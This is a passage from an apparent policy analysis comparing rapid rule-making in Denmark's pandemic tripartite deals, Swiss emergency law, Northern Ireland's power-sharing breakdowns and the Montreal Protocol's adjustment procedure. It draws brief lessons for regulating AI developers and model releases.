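The parties went on to negotiate separate agreements on subjects such as apprenticeships, work-sharing and the use of COVID-19 passes. FAOS's *Tripartite agreements helped Denmark through the pandemic* (2022) summarises an analysis that Christian Lyhne Ibsen wrote for the International Labour Organization. Ibsen counted 14 pandemic agreements, the last in April 2021. The unions' own list, FH's *Overview of the expiry of relief packages and initiatives due to COVID-19* (2022), has 21 by January 2022, two of them unrelated to the pandemic.

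Ibsen concluded that the agreements, together with aid packages for companies, had largely prevented economic collapse and mass layoffs. He relied on official documents and on interviews with FH and DA, which had negotiated the deals and had reason to think well of them. The effect of negotiating is also hard to separate from that of the money, since a government acting alone could have paid a similar subsidy. Ibsen did not expect the pace to last automatically, because earlier research had shown that tripartite agreements are a strategic tool for the government, unions and employers, not a fixed institution of the Danish labour market.

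The previous crisis supports his argument. Mailand (2019), in *Trepart under og efter krisen*, found that Denmark neither reached nor attempted a tripartite agreement in the first three and a half years after the financial crisis began. In 2010 the government cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two with hardly any input from unions or employers. It expected 2,000 to 4,000 people to use up their benefit before they found work, but by some counts about ten times as many did so in 2013. The next government adjusted the reform five times between 2012 and 2014, then appointed a commission that included unions and employers. The commission's proposals led to a new reform in 2015, though employers managed to protect the core of the 2010 reform.

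The tripartite talks that failed in 2012 were unusually broad, covering working time, training, labour migration and employment policy. Katzenstein thought small states were good at this kind of bargaining across many issues. The 2020 agreement covered one subject for three months.

Mailand compared 17 agreements from 1987 to 2017 with the state of the economy, the strength of unions and employers, and the strength and ideology of the government, and found only weak links. He concluded that the most important factor was what the government thought it would gain, in the particular situation, by involving unions and employers.

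### Why three days were enough

Austria reached a similar deal at about the same time. Unions and the chambers representing workers and businesses negotiated a new version of the country's short-time work scheme, under which the state helps pay employees whose hours a company has cut (Allinger, 2020, *Factsheet for measure AT-2020-10/229*). The new version applied from March 1. Companies could temporarily reduce hours to zero and paid only for the time people worked, while employees kept all or nearly all of their pay. By mid-May more than 1.3 million people were on the scheme. Its second version corrected a flaw that had left some employees underpaid, and the parties kept renegotiating the terms until the scheme ended in September 2023.

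By October 2020 the Austrian financial police had inspected 13,829 companies, mainly to check the short-time work rules, and had found far fewer violations than people had feared. This is some encouraging evidence of compliance, but companies had less reason to resist a rule that paid them than one that cost them money.

Austria and Denmark each had few organisations to consult, and these represented a large part of the economy. In Austria every company must belong to the Economic Chamber, and collective agreements cover nearly all employees (Eichhorst and Weishaupt 2013, *Mit Neo-Korporatismus durch die Krise?*). In Denmark the agreement needed only two signatures besides the government's.

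The Danish negotiators also had a working relationship. FH and DA were already involved in that spring's renewal of private-sector pay agreements. The painters' union could not reach a settlement with its employers, but the public conciliator consulted FH and DA and then included the union's members in a single proposal that went to a vote.

The speed of the pay talks disadvantaged some union members. On the Saturday when FH signed the wage agreement, bricklayers walled up the entrance to the conciliator's office to protest bargaining while members could not meet. Negotiators for construction workers in 3F, Denmark's largest union, had demanded a large rise in the lowest pay rates but settled for much less. Their leader said the result was not what they had fought for.

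Public money probably did even more to make the wage agreement easy. Brandl's *The cooperation between business organizations, trade unions and the state* draws on interviews with 28 representatives of governments, unions and employers, taken from a study of 19 rich countries. Unions and employers said one of their main reasons for cooperating was that it let them direct public funds to their own members. Meardi and Tassinari add that governments paid by borrowing, which postponed the argument over who would bear the cost. In the veto-player model, the subsidy enlarged the set of deals that all three parties preferred to the fallback, mass dismissals. The government first put the cost at 3.9 billion kroner, then at 4.6 billion after the March 30 improvements.

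The agreement was also due to expire on June 9, so a bad clause would do limited harm. The parties extended it to July 8, then to August 29. During the second extension, employees had to take three weeks of holiday for which companies received no subsidy. Three economists advising the government had recommended against a long extension, and the parties agreed to discuss a work-sharing scheme that drew on the economists' principles. In December, when restrictions tightened again, the parties brought the subsidy back. According to FH's *Aftale om forlængelse af trepartsaftalen om genindførsel af lønkompensation* (2021), they agreed that it would run until the restrictions ended. They therefore did not have to guess how long the emergency would last.

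Denmark met all these conditions at once, so its case cannot show which were necessary. It also provides no evidence that negotiated rules last, because no one wanted this agreement to last.

### Standing institutions and political will

Meardi and Tassinari's study of Italy, France and Germany from March 2020 to April 2021 only partly supports the idea that Denmark acted quickly because of its established institutions. If that were the reason, countries with weaker institutions should have negotiated less or more slowly.

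Italy had never made tripartite negotiation a regular institution, and its governments had sidelined unions and employers for two decades. Yet on March 14, the day of the Danish agreement, Italian unions and employers signed a protocol on infection control at work, at the government's invitation and after wildcat strikes had made the matter urgent. Germany had a much stronger tradition of cooperation between unions and employers, but held no formal tripartite talks on its economic response. Ministers consulted the two sides informally about expanding short-time work, but often left them little time to comment. Unions protested that the scheme initially replaced no more than 60 percent of lost pay, and their pressure eventually led the government to raise the rate. In France the prime minister promised regular videoconferences with unions and employers, which Meardi and Tassinari describe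 as "a rather empty exercise".

Governments that decided alone also acted quickly. Italy created a special wage fund in March 2020, and France expanded a short-time work scheme that covered up to 8.4 million workers in April. Denmark therefore managed to negotiate without losing time, but it did not act faster than these governments.

Existing channels can speed up agreement, but they do not predict it when political will is missing, as Meardi and Tassinari noted of the previous recession. Denmark fits this pattern, since FH's predecessor and DA already existed in 2010, when the government chose not to negotiate.

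Institutions seem to matter more for what talks produce than for whether they happen. In 2020, Brandl found tripartite dialogue in 16 of the 19 countries he studied, up from 11 in the years before. The 16 included four liberal market economies, most with little tradition of such dialogue. But in Britain the talks mainly produced joint statements of unity with few details, while governments in countries such as Germany and Austria worked out policies with unions and employers. Brandl's interviewees were mostly senior people who had taken part in the talks, so they may have overstated the value of the dialogue.

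### A hazard that came from outside

None of the parties to the Danish agreement had caused the virus or denied that it was dangerous. Unions and employers negotiated about who would pay for the consequences, not how to contain the virus. According to Soested and Munkholm, the government imposed the lockdown and decided on the first phase of reopening by itself, on the advice of the health authorities. A wage deal can also make up for delay by backdating payments, whereas a safety rule adopted after an accident cannot undo it.

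Agreement was harder where the talks concerned the source of infection. In Italy the dispute was over which workplaces were essential and could stay open. The government ordered closures on March 14 and more on March 22, but granted exceptions under pressure from Confindustria, the main employers' association. The three largest union confederations threatened a general strike, and on March 24 they won an agreement on a narrower list. The new list was also better designed, because the unions and employers sorted businesses by the familiar boundaries of their own pay agreements, while the government had used statistical codes that were a poor guide to health risks.

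In Germany, meat-processing plants with very poor working conditions had mass Covid-19 outbreaks in the spring and summer of 2020. In December, the country passed a law banning subcontracting in the industry. Meardi and Tassinari attribute the ban to public campaigns and union pressure outside the tripartite talks.

A company negotiating about the dangers of its own AI models is in a position more like the meat industry's than DA's. It may doubt that the danger exists, it usually knows more about the evidence than the other negotiators, and the rule would cost it money rather than bring in a subsidy. If the talks fail and no rule follows, it can carry on as before. The Italian unions overcame a similar problem in ten days because the people at risk were workers the factories needed, who could stop production, but most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no comparable power over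 its developer.

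## Emergency rule in Switzerland and breakdown in Northern Ireland

Denmark's government, unions and employers agreed in three days, but often the parties will not agree in time. The outcome then depends on what the rest of the system can do without them. Switzerland and Northern Ireland both have consociational institutions, which share power between communities that once fought each other, though the Swiss civil war was short and ended in 1847. The Swiss government can act immediately and seek consent afterwards. In Northern Ireland, either of two parties can bring down the government by leaving it, and the UK parliament then fills some of the gaps.

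### The ordinary Swiss pace

A Swiss law usually begins as a draft by an official, a working group or an outside expert. A commission, made up mostly of representatives of the interests concerned, may then rework it. The cantons, the parties and the main organisations then comment in writing in a consultation procedure, which is also open to anyone else. *Le processus législatif* (Sciarini, 2022) describes the remaining steps. The Federal Council, the seven-member national government, adopts a final bill and sends it to parliament, where both chambers must pass the same text. If they still disagree after two rounds of amendments, a joint conference writes a compromise, and the bill fails if either chamber rejects the compromise. After parliament passes a law, 50,000 voters can force a referendum by signing a petition within 100 days.

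The referendum is the last stage of Swiss lawmaking, but it influences the earlier ones. The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the fear of losing at the polls pushes the authorities to seek broad agreement early and to invite any organisation that could plausibly collect the signatures to force a vote. This is a variant of the shadow of hierarchy in which the threat comes from voters instead of the state.

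In *Les effets de la consultation sur les processus de décision* (Sciarini, 2011), the same political scientist measured how long the process took, in months. The figures leave out laws that began as popular initiatives:

| Phase | 1971–1976, mean | 1971–1976, median | 1995–1999, mean | 1995–1999, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before parliament | 41 | 28 | 35 | 18 |
| In parliament | 8 | 7 | 12 | 9 |
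| After parliament | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole process | 57 | 39 | 51 | 33 |

Half of the laws took about three years or longer, and most of that time passed before parliament saw a bill. Consultation took three months on average, while expert commissions, where the government used them, took about twenty months. Sciarini still concludes that consultation lengthens the process considerably. Some of the extra time is presumably spent preparing the consultation and working through the replies.

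It is unclear what Switzerland gains from the time it spends on consultation. In the 1995–1999 parliament, bills that had gone through a consultation or an expert commission met as much conflict as other bills, even after Sciarini controlled for their other characteristics. Opponents were also just as likely to force a referendum on them. Consultation sometimes made the conflict worse because it obliged parties and interest groups to reveal their positions. Only early, private talks with a few key groups seemed to reduce conflict, and only in some cases. Such talks are selective and hard for outsiders to see.

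These results cast some doubt on the idea that hearing everybody protects a rule from later attack. But they are old, and they don't cover the quality of the laws or how easily officials could apply them. Another researcher, who followed fourteen laws from 2006 and 2007, thought consultation had a considerable influence on their content. Sciarini replied that the changes in six of them were minor.

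More recent figures suggest the pace has not changed much. A University of Bern evaluation commissioned by the Swiss Parliament (2019) found that the government took about three years and four months on average to carry out a request parliament had adopted. Swissinfo's *How many steps does it take to pass a Swiss law?* reports the Federal Chancellery's estimate that a law takes from twelve months to more than ten years.

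Switzerland plans to regulate AI through its ordinary legislative process. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and gave the justice ministry nearly two years, until the end of 2026, to prepare a bill for consultation. At the typical pace of the 1990s, three months of consultation, nine in parliament and four afterwards would add another sixteen months. The law could hardly take effect before the spring of 2028, even without counting the time officials need to rework the text between stages.

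### Power to act first

The Swiss constitution also has a much faster route. Article 185(3) lets the Federal Council issue time-limited ordinances to counter existing or imminent threats of serious disruption to public order or security. According to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*, Article 184(3) gives it a similar power in foreign policy.

The government used emergency powers to rescue the bank UBS in 2008, and parliament then set firmer limits on those powers, which have applied since May 2011. Under the text published by droit-bilingue.ch, an ordinance under Article 185(3) lapses after six months unless the government has sent parliament a bill to put its content into law. The government may instead propose that parliament issue an ordinance, which can last at most three years. Foreign-policy ordinances can run for up to four years. The government can extend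 them once, and then has six months to present a bill.

Parliament can also act quickly under Article 165 of the constitution, which lets a majority of all members of each chamber put a law into force immediately. Opponents can still demand a referendum, and if they do, the law expires one year after parliament passed it unless voters have accepted it by then. The Swiss Parliament counted 22 urgent laws in the 2019–2023 legislative term, the most since its records began in 1995.

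The emergency ordinances are less alarming than they sound, partly because the Federal Council is a power-sharing body. Its seven members come from the four largest parties, so an ordinance is never the work of one party. The council also decides by majority, and no party can bring it down by walking out. The weak point is that the six-month limit applies only to the government's bill. Once the government submits the bill, the ordinance stays in force until parliament rejects the bill or the new law takes effect, so a slow parliament can keep an emergency rule in force without voting for it.

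### Three votes on the Covid-19 Act

On March 16, 2020, the Federal Council ordered most shops, restaurants and leisure venues to close from midnight. Parliament had broken off its session the day before and did not meet again until May. In the meantime ministers governed by ordinance, partly under the existing Epidemics Act and partly under the constitution. They banned non-urgent medical treatment, and within ten days of the closures they had set up a scheme of state-guaranteed bank loans to companies.

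| Date | Days after the closure order | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2020 | 149 | The government sends parliament the Covid-19 bill |
| September 25, 2020 | 193 | Parliament passes it as an urgent law |
| June 13, 2021 | 454 | Voters accept the law, with 60.2 percent in favour |
| November 28, 2021 | 622 | Voters accept changes that include the Covid certificate, with 62.0 percent |
| June 18, 2023 | 1,189 | Voters accept an extension of some provisions to mid-2024, with 61.9 percent |

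The government shortened the consultation on the bill to three weeks, but the emergency law still took more than six months, about fifteen times as long as Denmark's act on wage subsidies. The delay was tolerable because the ordinances were already in force.

Opponents of the restrictions collected enough signatures to force a referendum three times and lost each vote. These votes are about as direct a measure of consent as any in the cases so far, and the size of the majority hardly changed in two years. The first result probably overstates support for the restrictions, because the law also contained financial aid that many businesses depended on, and a defeat would have ended that aid in September 2021. The aid probably distorted the June 2023 result less, when most of the restrictions had gone. Voters who judge a measure afterwards know much more about the hazard and how the government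 has used its powers, but they can no longer choose whether the measure happens.

The courts also left the pandemic measures in place in at least one large case. In February 2026, the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a hospital group's claim for 15.7 million francs over the ban on non-urgent treatment (Bundesgericht, *Verbot nicht dringender medizinischer Eingriffe zu Beginn der Corona-Pandemie*, 2026).

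### Four days in March 2023

The rescue of Credit Suisse was a harder test, because the emergency measures took property from particular people. The government had foreseen part of the problem. Année politique suisse's *Ausgewählte Beiträge der Schweizer Politik* reports that in March 2022 the government announced it wanted a public liquidity backstop, under which the state would guarantee emergency loans to a bank too important to fail. It pursued this through ordinary legislation, and no bill had reached parliament when Credit Suisse ran short of cash a year later.

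The government had little time to act, according to the court's account of the crisis, which the legal database Omnilex reproduces. In a single day the bank's share price fell by 30 percent and customers withdrew 13.2 billion francs. On March 16, 2023, the bank lost another 14 to 17 billion. An emergency ordinance creating the backstop took effect at eight that evening, but the government did not publish it until March 19. That day it also amended the ordinance so that UBS could take over Credit Suisse without following the usual merger law, which meant neither bank's shareholders had to vote. It also guaranteed some of UBS's possible losses.

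So the slow process did contribute something, because officials had already been working on the backstop for a year when they needed it. According to the Swiss federal government's summary of a parliamentary inquiry, published in December 2024, the inquiry concluded that the authorities had averted a worldwide financial crisis.

Approval after the fact mattered much less here than in the pandemic. When parliament met in April 2023, the lower house refused to approve state commitments of 109 billion francs. The refusal had no effect, because six members of parliament on a joint finance delegation had already approved the money on March 19. By April nobody could have undone the takeover anyway. The government did send parliament its backstop bill in September 2023, just within the six-month limit.

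### Do emergency rules hold up in court?

The most serious legal challenge concerns a clause the government added on March 19. It allowed FINMA, the financial regulator, to order a bank to write off part of its capital. FINMA used it the same day to wipe out about 16.5 billion francs of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, debt that a bank can cancel if it gets into certain kinds of trouble. About 3,000 bondholders appealed, in some 360 cases.

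In October 2025 the lower court ruled for the bondholders. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) gives two main reasons. First, the event that would have allowed a write-off under the bonds' terms had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's help had only supplied it with cash. Second, such a serious interference with property needed a clear basis in law. The court found none in the banking statutes and held the emergency clause unconstitutional on several grounds. It revoked FINMA's order but has not decided whether the bonds must be restored.

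FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the remaining cases until the Supreme Court rules. The appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

The Supreme Court has otherwise sided with the government. In October 2025 it dismissed a claim for 140,783 francs by a shareholder who had received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 in Credit Suisse (Bundesgericht, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). In written reasons published almost a year later, the judges held that the conditions for emergency law had been met in March 2023, though according to a commentary in Bilanz they left some possibilities open (*Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht*, 2026). In October 2026 the court also found that the finance ministry had lawfully cut the bonuses of the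 bank's top three levels of managers (finews.com, *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). That decision reversed another ruling by the Federal Administrative Court, but the dispute was largely over how to interpret the Banking Act, so it is a weak guide to the bond case.

It is too early to say whether Switzerland's emergency rules will hold up. The ordinance served its purpose in four days, but three and a half years later the largest dispute about it is still open. If the bondholders win, they may be owed a great deal of money, but Credit Suisse will not be restored. Because Switzerland acted first, the argument came after the decision instead of before it, and much of it became about compensation.

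### How Northern Ireland shares power

Northern Ireland's institutions come from the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended thirty years of conflict between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Each of the 90 members of its Assembly registers as unionist, nationalist or other. The government, called the Executive, has two heads with equal powers. The largest party nominates the First Minister, and the largest party on the other side nominates the deputy First Minister. If either resigns, the other loses office too. Parties willing to serve share most of the other ministries in proportion to their seats.

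Some decisions, including the budget and the election of the Assembly's Speaker, need cross-community consent. This requires either a majority of those voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, or 60 percent of those voting, including at least 40 percent of each group. A petition of concern with 30 signatures extends the same test to other votes.

These rules can let one large party block a measure that most members support. After the 2022 election the Assembly had 37 unionists, of whom 25 belonged to the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). Suppose the DUP votes against a measure that needs cross-community consent and the other 65 members all vote for it. The measure has 72 percent of the vote but the support of only 12 of the 37 unionists, or 32 percent, so it fails both tests.

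Parties used the petition of concern for more than matters of communal survival. In November 2015 the Assembly voted for same-sex marriage by 53 to 52, and a DUP petition blocked it. Westminster tightened the procedure in 2022, so a petition now needs signatures from at least two parties and a fourteen-day wait. The change did not limit parties' stronger option, which is to resign.

### Five years without a government

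On January 9, 2017, the deputy First Minister, Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, resigned over the DUP's handling of a heating subsidy that had run far over budget. The parties did not form another Executive until January 11, 2020. On February 3, 2022, the DUP's Paul Givan resigned as First Minister to protest post-Brexit checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. Other ministers stayed on until October with limited powers. After the May election the DUP refused to help elect a Speaker, so the Assembly could not sit as normal until February 3, 2024. Including earlier suspensions, Northern Ireland went without its own government for about ten of the twenty-four years after power-sharing began in December 1999.

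Each political walkout stopped decisions that mostly had nothing to do with it. An expert panel recommended a large reorganisation of hospitals in October 2016, but for three years no minister was in office to take it forward. Health workers went on strike over pay in December 2019. In January 2024 more than 100,000 public employees went on strike because nobody in Belfast could settle their pay.

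Civil servants kept the departments running, but their authority was uncertain. When the head of one department approved a large waste incinerator in 2017, the courts ruled that officials could not make such a decision without a minister. In 2018, Westminster passed a law that let officials act if they thought doing so was in the public interest.

Westminster also passed budgets and some laws in the Assembly's place. An inquiry into the abuse of children in institutions published its report in January 2017, days after McGuinness resigned, but the victims waited until November 2019 for an act that set up compensation. In early 2023 Westminster completed a change to the rules on organ donation that the Assembly had approved a year before. The UK government was reluctant to impose full direct rule because it would have angered nationalists and left the local parties with less reason to return.

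Westminster's boldest intervention came in July 2019, when members of the UK parliament added abortion reform and same-sex marriage to a bill about Northern Ireland. Both reforms would go ahead unless the parties restored the Executive by October 21. In veto-player theory, this was a new fallback rule. The DUP opposed both changes and so had a strong reason to want a deal, but Sinn Féin supported them and now had a reason to wait. Unionists recalled the Assembly on the last day but could not elect a Speaker without nationalists, so the reforms went ahead. A fallback that suits one party can prolong a deadlock, even when it solves the problem that the deadlock created.

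Having an Executive did not guarantee quick decisions in an emergency. In November 2020, as Covid-19 restrictions were about to expire, the DUP used a cross-community vote among ministers to block the health minister's plan to extend them by two weeks. The ministers settled on one week, and a few days later agreed on a stricter lockdown to begin on November 27. In Switzerland, an expiry date protects the public from an over-eager government, but here it helped those who wanted the restrictions to end.

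### Built to keep the peace

The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, the best-known academic defenders of the Northern Irish arrangement, would object to judging it by its speed. The conflict killed more than 3,500 people, and since the mid-2000s annual deaths have mostly been in single figures. Mutual vetoes allowed recent enemies to share a government without fearing how the other side would use it. By that standard, leaving hospital plans undecided for a few years is a minor failing.

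Nationalists also had good reason to distrust emergency powers. In 1922 the unionist government of Northern Ireland took sweeping powers of arrest and internment under a Special Powers Act that was meant to last a year. The Belfast parliament kept renewing the Act, then made it permanent in 1933, and it remained in force until 1973. The authorities used it mainly against nationalists. An expiry date does not protect a minority if the same majority can renew the law each time.

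The defence is strong but doesn't cover every feature of the system. The main ceasefires came before the Agreement, so the institutions cannot fully explain the peace, which also held while they were suspended. The daily work of power-sharing may therefore matter less than the guarantee that neither side can govern alone. That guarantee might survive if a party that walked out lost its ministries while the rest of the government continued. The cross-community Alliance Party has proposed reforms of this kind. It is uncertain whether people in Northern Ireland would accept a government without one community's main party as legitimate, so London's reluctance to test this is understandable.

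### Consent afterwards

Both systems let minorities stop a decision, but they place the burden differently. Swiss opponents of an emergency law must collect 50,000 signatures and then win a majority vote, while the law stays in force. In Northern Ireland, those who want a decision must first get the other side to return. The Swiss system is therefore much faster, yet it still lets opponents challenge the law.

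The Swiss emergency clause probably works for reasons that would be hard to copy quickly. Voters accepted it as part of the constitution long before they knew whom it would hurt, the body that uses it includes all the main parties, and courts can review what that body does. Without a shared government, the same clause would look more like Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act.

Later consent is also a better substitute for prior consent when officials can reverse the measure. If Swiss voters had rejected the Covid certificate in November 2021, its legal basis would have lapsed the following March, and people would no longer have needed one to enter a restaurant. But nobody could have separated the two banks after the weekend of March 19. An order to hold back a new AI model resembles the certificate rule, since officials can lift it later, although the company may lose customers in the meantime.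 Permission to publish a model's weights is closer to the bank merger, because a later vote cannot remove the copies people have already made.

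## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

Governments that join the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, consent in advance to a procedure for tightening its rules. Each tightening then binds all of them, including any that opposed it. Switzerland, by contrast, lets its government act first and asks for consent afterwards.

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage it. Talks began in 1981, but the Vienna Convention of 1985 required only cooperation on research and unspecified "appropriate" measures. Governments agreed on binding cuts in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, after about nine months of formal negotiation. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal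 Protocol*, notes that when the talks began, nobody had seen CFCs destroy the ozone layer and industry had no ready substitute. She thinks governments could not have agreed in 1985 or 1987 on everything they later adopted.

### Adjustments and amendments

For each group of chemicals, the Protocol limits a country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Each chemical counts according to how much ozone it destroys:

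$$C = \sum_i k_i\,(P_i + I_i - E_i)$$

Here *P*, *I* and *E* are the tonnes of chemical *i* that the country produces, imports and exports, and *k* is the chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The limit is a percentage of consumption in a base year, 1986 for the main CFCs. Governments can therefore tighten the rule by lowering a percentage or bringing forward a date. The treaty calls such a change an adjustment.

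Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its current text, sets out the adjustment procedure. An adjustment must rest on an expert assessment, and the parties must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party six months after the United Nations formally notifies them, without any country having to ratify it.

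Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. According to DeSombre, 170 countries had joined the Protocol by September 1999, but only 136 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and 99 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, describes this as a general risk of amendments, which can leave members with different obligations.

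The six months for an adjustment run from the notification, not from the decision, so the real wait is longer. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) give the dates for three rounds:

| Meeting | Parties adopted the adjustments | Binding on every party | Days between |
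|---|---|---|---|
| London | June 29, 1990 | March 7, 1991 | 251 |
| Copenhagen | November 25, 1992 | September 22, 1993 | 301 |
| Vienna | December 7, 1995 | August 5, 1996 | 242 |

The parties adopted the London Amendment on the same day as the London adjustments, but it came into force 773 days later, on August 10, 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

### From a halving to a ban

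The 1987 protocol required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1999. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), a copy of the original text, contains an unusual fallback rule under which the halving would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Anyone who wanted a weaker rule therefore had to assemble that majority. The parties agreed to the fallback before they knew how bad the damage was, which the veto-player model suggests is the easiest time to do so.

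The evidence soon got worse. Scientists found losses of ozone about three times greater than they had expected, and tied the hole over Antarctica to CFCs. In London in 1990 the parties replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the phase-out to 1996. This is what each version allowed a developed country that had consumed 100 units of CFCs in 1986, leaving aside small exceptions such as essential uses:

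| Version | 1994 | 1996 | 2000 | Total, 1994–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 485 |
| London, 1990 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 225 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Over those seven years, the two adjustments cut the permitted total by about 90 percent. Developing countries had ten more years to comply and had to stop by 2010.

Controlling a chemical that is not yet on the list takes much longer. In 2007 the parties agreed to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, about six months after Micronesia began to campaign for it. Micronesia then wanted to limit HFCs, which had in turn replaced HCFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and controlling them required an amendment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) describes the seven years between the first proposal in 2009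 and the Kigali Amendment. The need for an amendment only partly explains the delay. Several governments also doubted that an ozone treaty should cover a climate problem, and hot countries worried about air conditioning.

### A vote that nobody called

The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the CFC rules by consensus every time. Grist reports that they did not vote on anything until 2016, and they adopted the Kigali Amendment that year by consensus too.

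The option to vote can affect bargaining even if no one uses it. In the earlier example, the four players want safety rules of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the current rule is 4. Under unanimity, the first player can block any change. If three votes are enough and the first player expects the others to impose 7, it does better to accept 6, and the others may offer 6 because they would rather have its cooperation. An observer would see only a consensus on 6. The environmental lawyer Melissa Blue Sky told Grist, "The only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote."

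The United Nations climate talks, by contrast, have no such threat of a vote on substantive decisions. In *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, Depledge (2024) recounts how, before the first conference in 1995, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by American lobbyists, blocked a standard rule allowing votes as a last resort. Governments have decided by consensus ever since, and a few objections have often weakened or postponed a decision. On minor procedural matters, where voting is possible, chairs have sometimes threatened to call a vote, and the holdouts have usually backed down.

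That supports the argument, but the two treaties differ in much more than their voting rules. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes American support for the ozone treaty and rejection of the Kyoto climate treaty to each treaty's perceived costs and benefits for the United States. The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison understates how much the two problems differ. Depledge herself does not think the lack of voting is the main reason for slow progress on climate.

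The voting rule also determines who has to be persuaded. Until the London Amendment, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the big industrial countries. The amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. After that, developing countries could block an adjustment if most of them opposed it, however little they consumed.

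A habit of never voting also has drawbacks. In November 2025 Czechia sought a vacant seat on the committee that reviews compliance. Twenty-four countries spoke in its favour, but Russia objected, with Kyrgyzstan's support. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the parties left the seat empty rather than outvote Russia, and planned to return to the matter at an extra meeting in 2026.

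### Panels, money and trade bans

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments decide on each tightening after experts have informed them, whereas Sweden's pension brake applies a formula automatically. Three standing panels cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and costs. The technology panel has more than 150 unpaid experts and writes up to 18 reports a year. Panel members often answer delegates' questions at the start of negotiating sessions.

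The panels make it harder to argue from invented numbers, though they do not settle political disputes. Before the Kigali deal, the technology panel compared four proposals for cutting HFCs in developing countries. It estimated that the North American plan would avoid the equivalent of about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and cost the treaty's fund 3.4 to 5.3 billion dollars, while India's slower plan would avoid 26 billion tonnes and cost 9.3 to 14.2 billion. The United States used the figures to argue for early cuts. Saudi Arabia and others replied that the panel had left out some of the costs, and the parties eventually gave India, Pakistan and the Gulf states a later schedule.

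The fund, which the parties set up in 1990, pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. The treaty states that their ability to comply will depend on this money and on access to technology. In the veto-player model, the fund is a side payment. In 2023 the parties agreed to put almost 1 billion dollars into it over three years. DeSombre recounts that the fund's executive committee once rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

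Trade measures discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. From 1990 the parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from those countries, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them, unless a country could show that it was following the rules anyway. An outvoted government could withdraw, but it would then face these bans. The parties were much slower to restrict trade with members. They first suspended a member's trading rights in November 2025, after North Korea had ignored repeated warnings about its use of HCFCs. The controls also created a black market in CFCs, which DeSombre considered a side effect of the measures countries chose to implement the treaty.

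### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11, an ingredient of insulating foam, by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. In 2018 scientists reported that its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before, which meant emissions had risen. Scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China, where campaigners had found foam makers using the chemical. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back.

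The case counts against the treaty on compliance but is more encouraging on detection, because the stations that detected the violation did not rely on government reports. However, detection took about five years.

The parties have had less success with HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. In 2023, emissions exceeded what countries had reported by 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes. Each tonne warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to 142 to 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The scientific panel attributed 30 to 50 percent of the unexplained emissions to eastern China. Chinese delegates asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions and why the United States was delaying its data. Atmospheric measurements can detect emissions, but they don't always identify who is responsible or lead them to stop.

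### Does the analogy hold for AI?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the Protocol's phase-out of CFCs as a precedent for a global ban on advanced AI development outside a single international body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests the treaty's scientific panel as one possible model for an expert commission on frontier AI. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the treaty worked because scientists agreed on the risk, alternatives were available, and poorer countries received help. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

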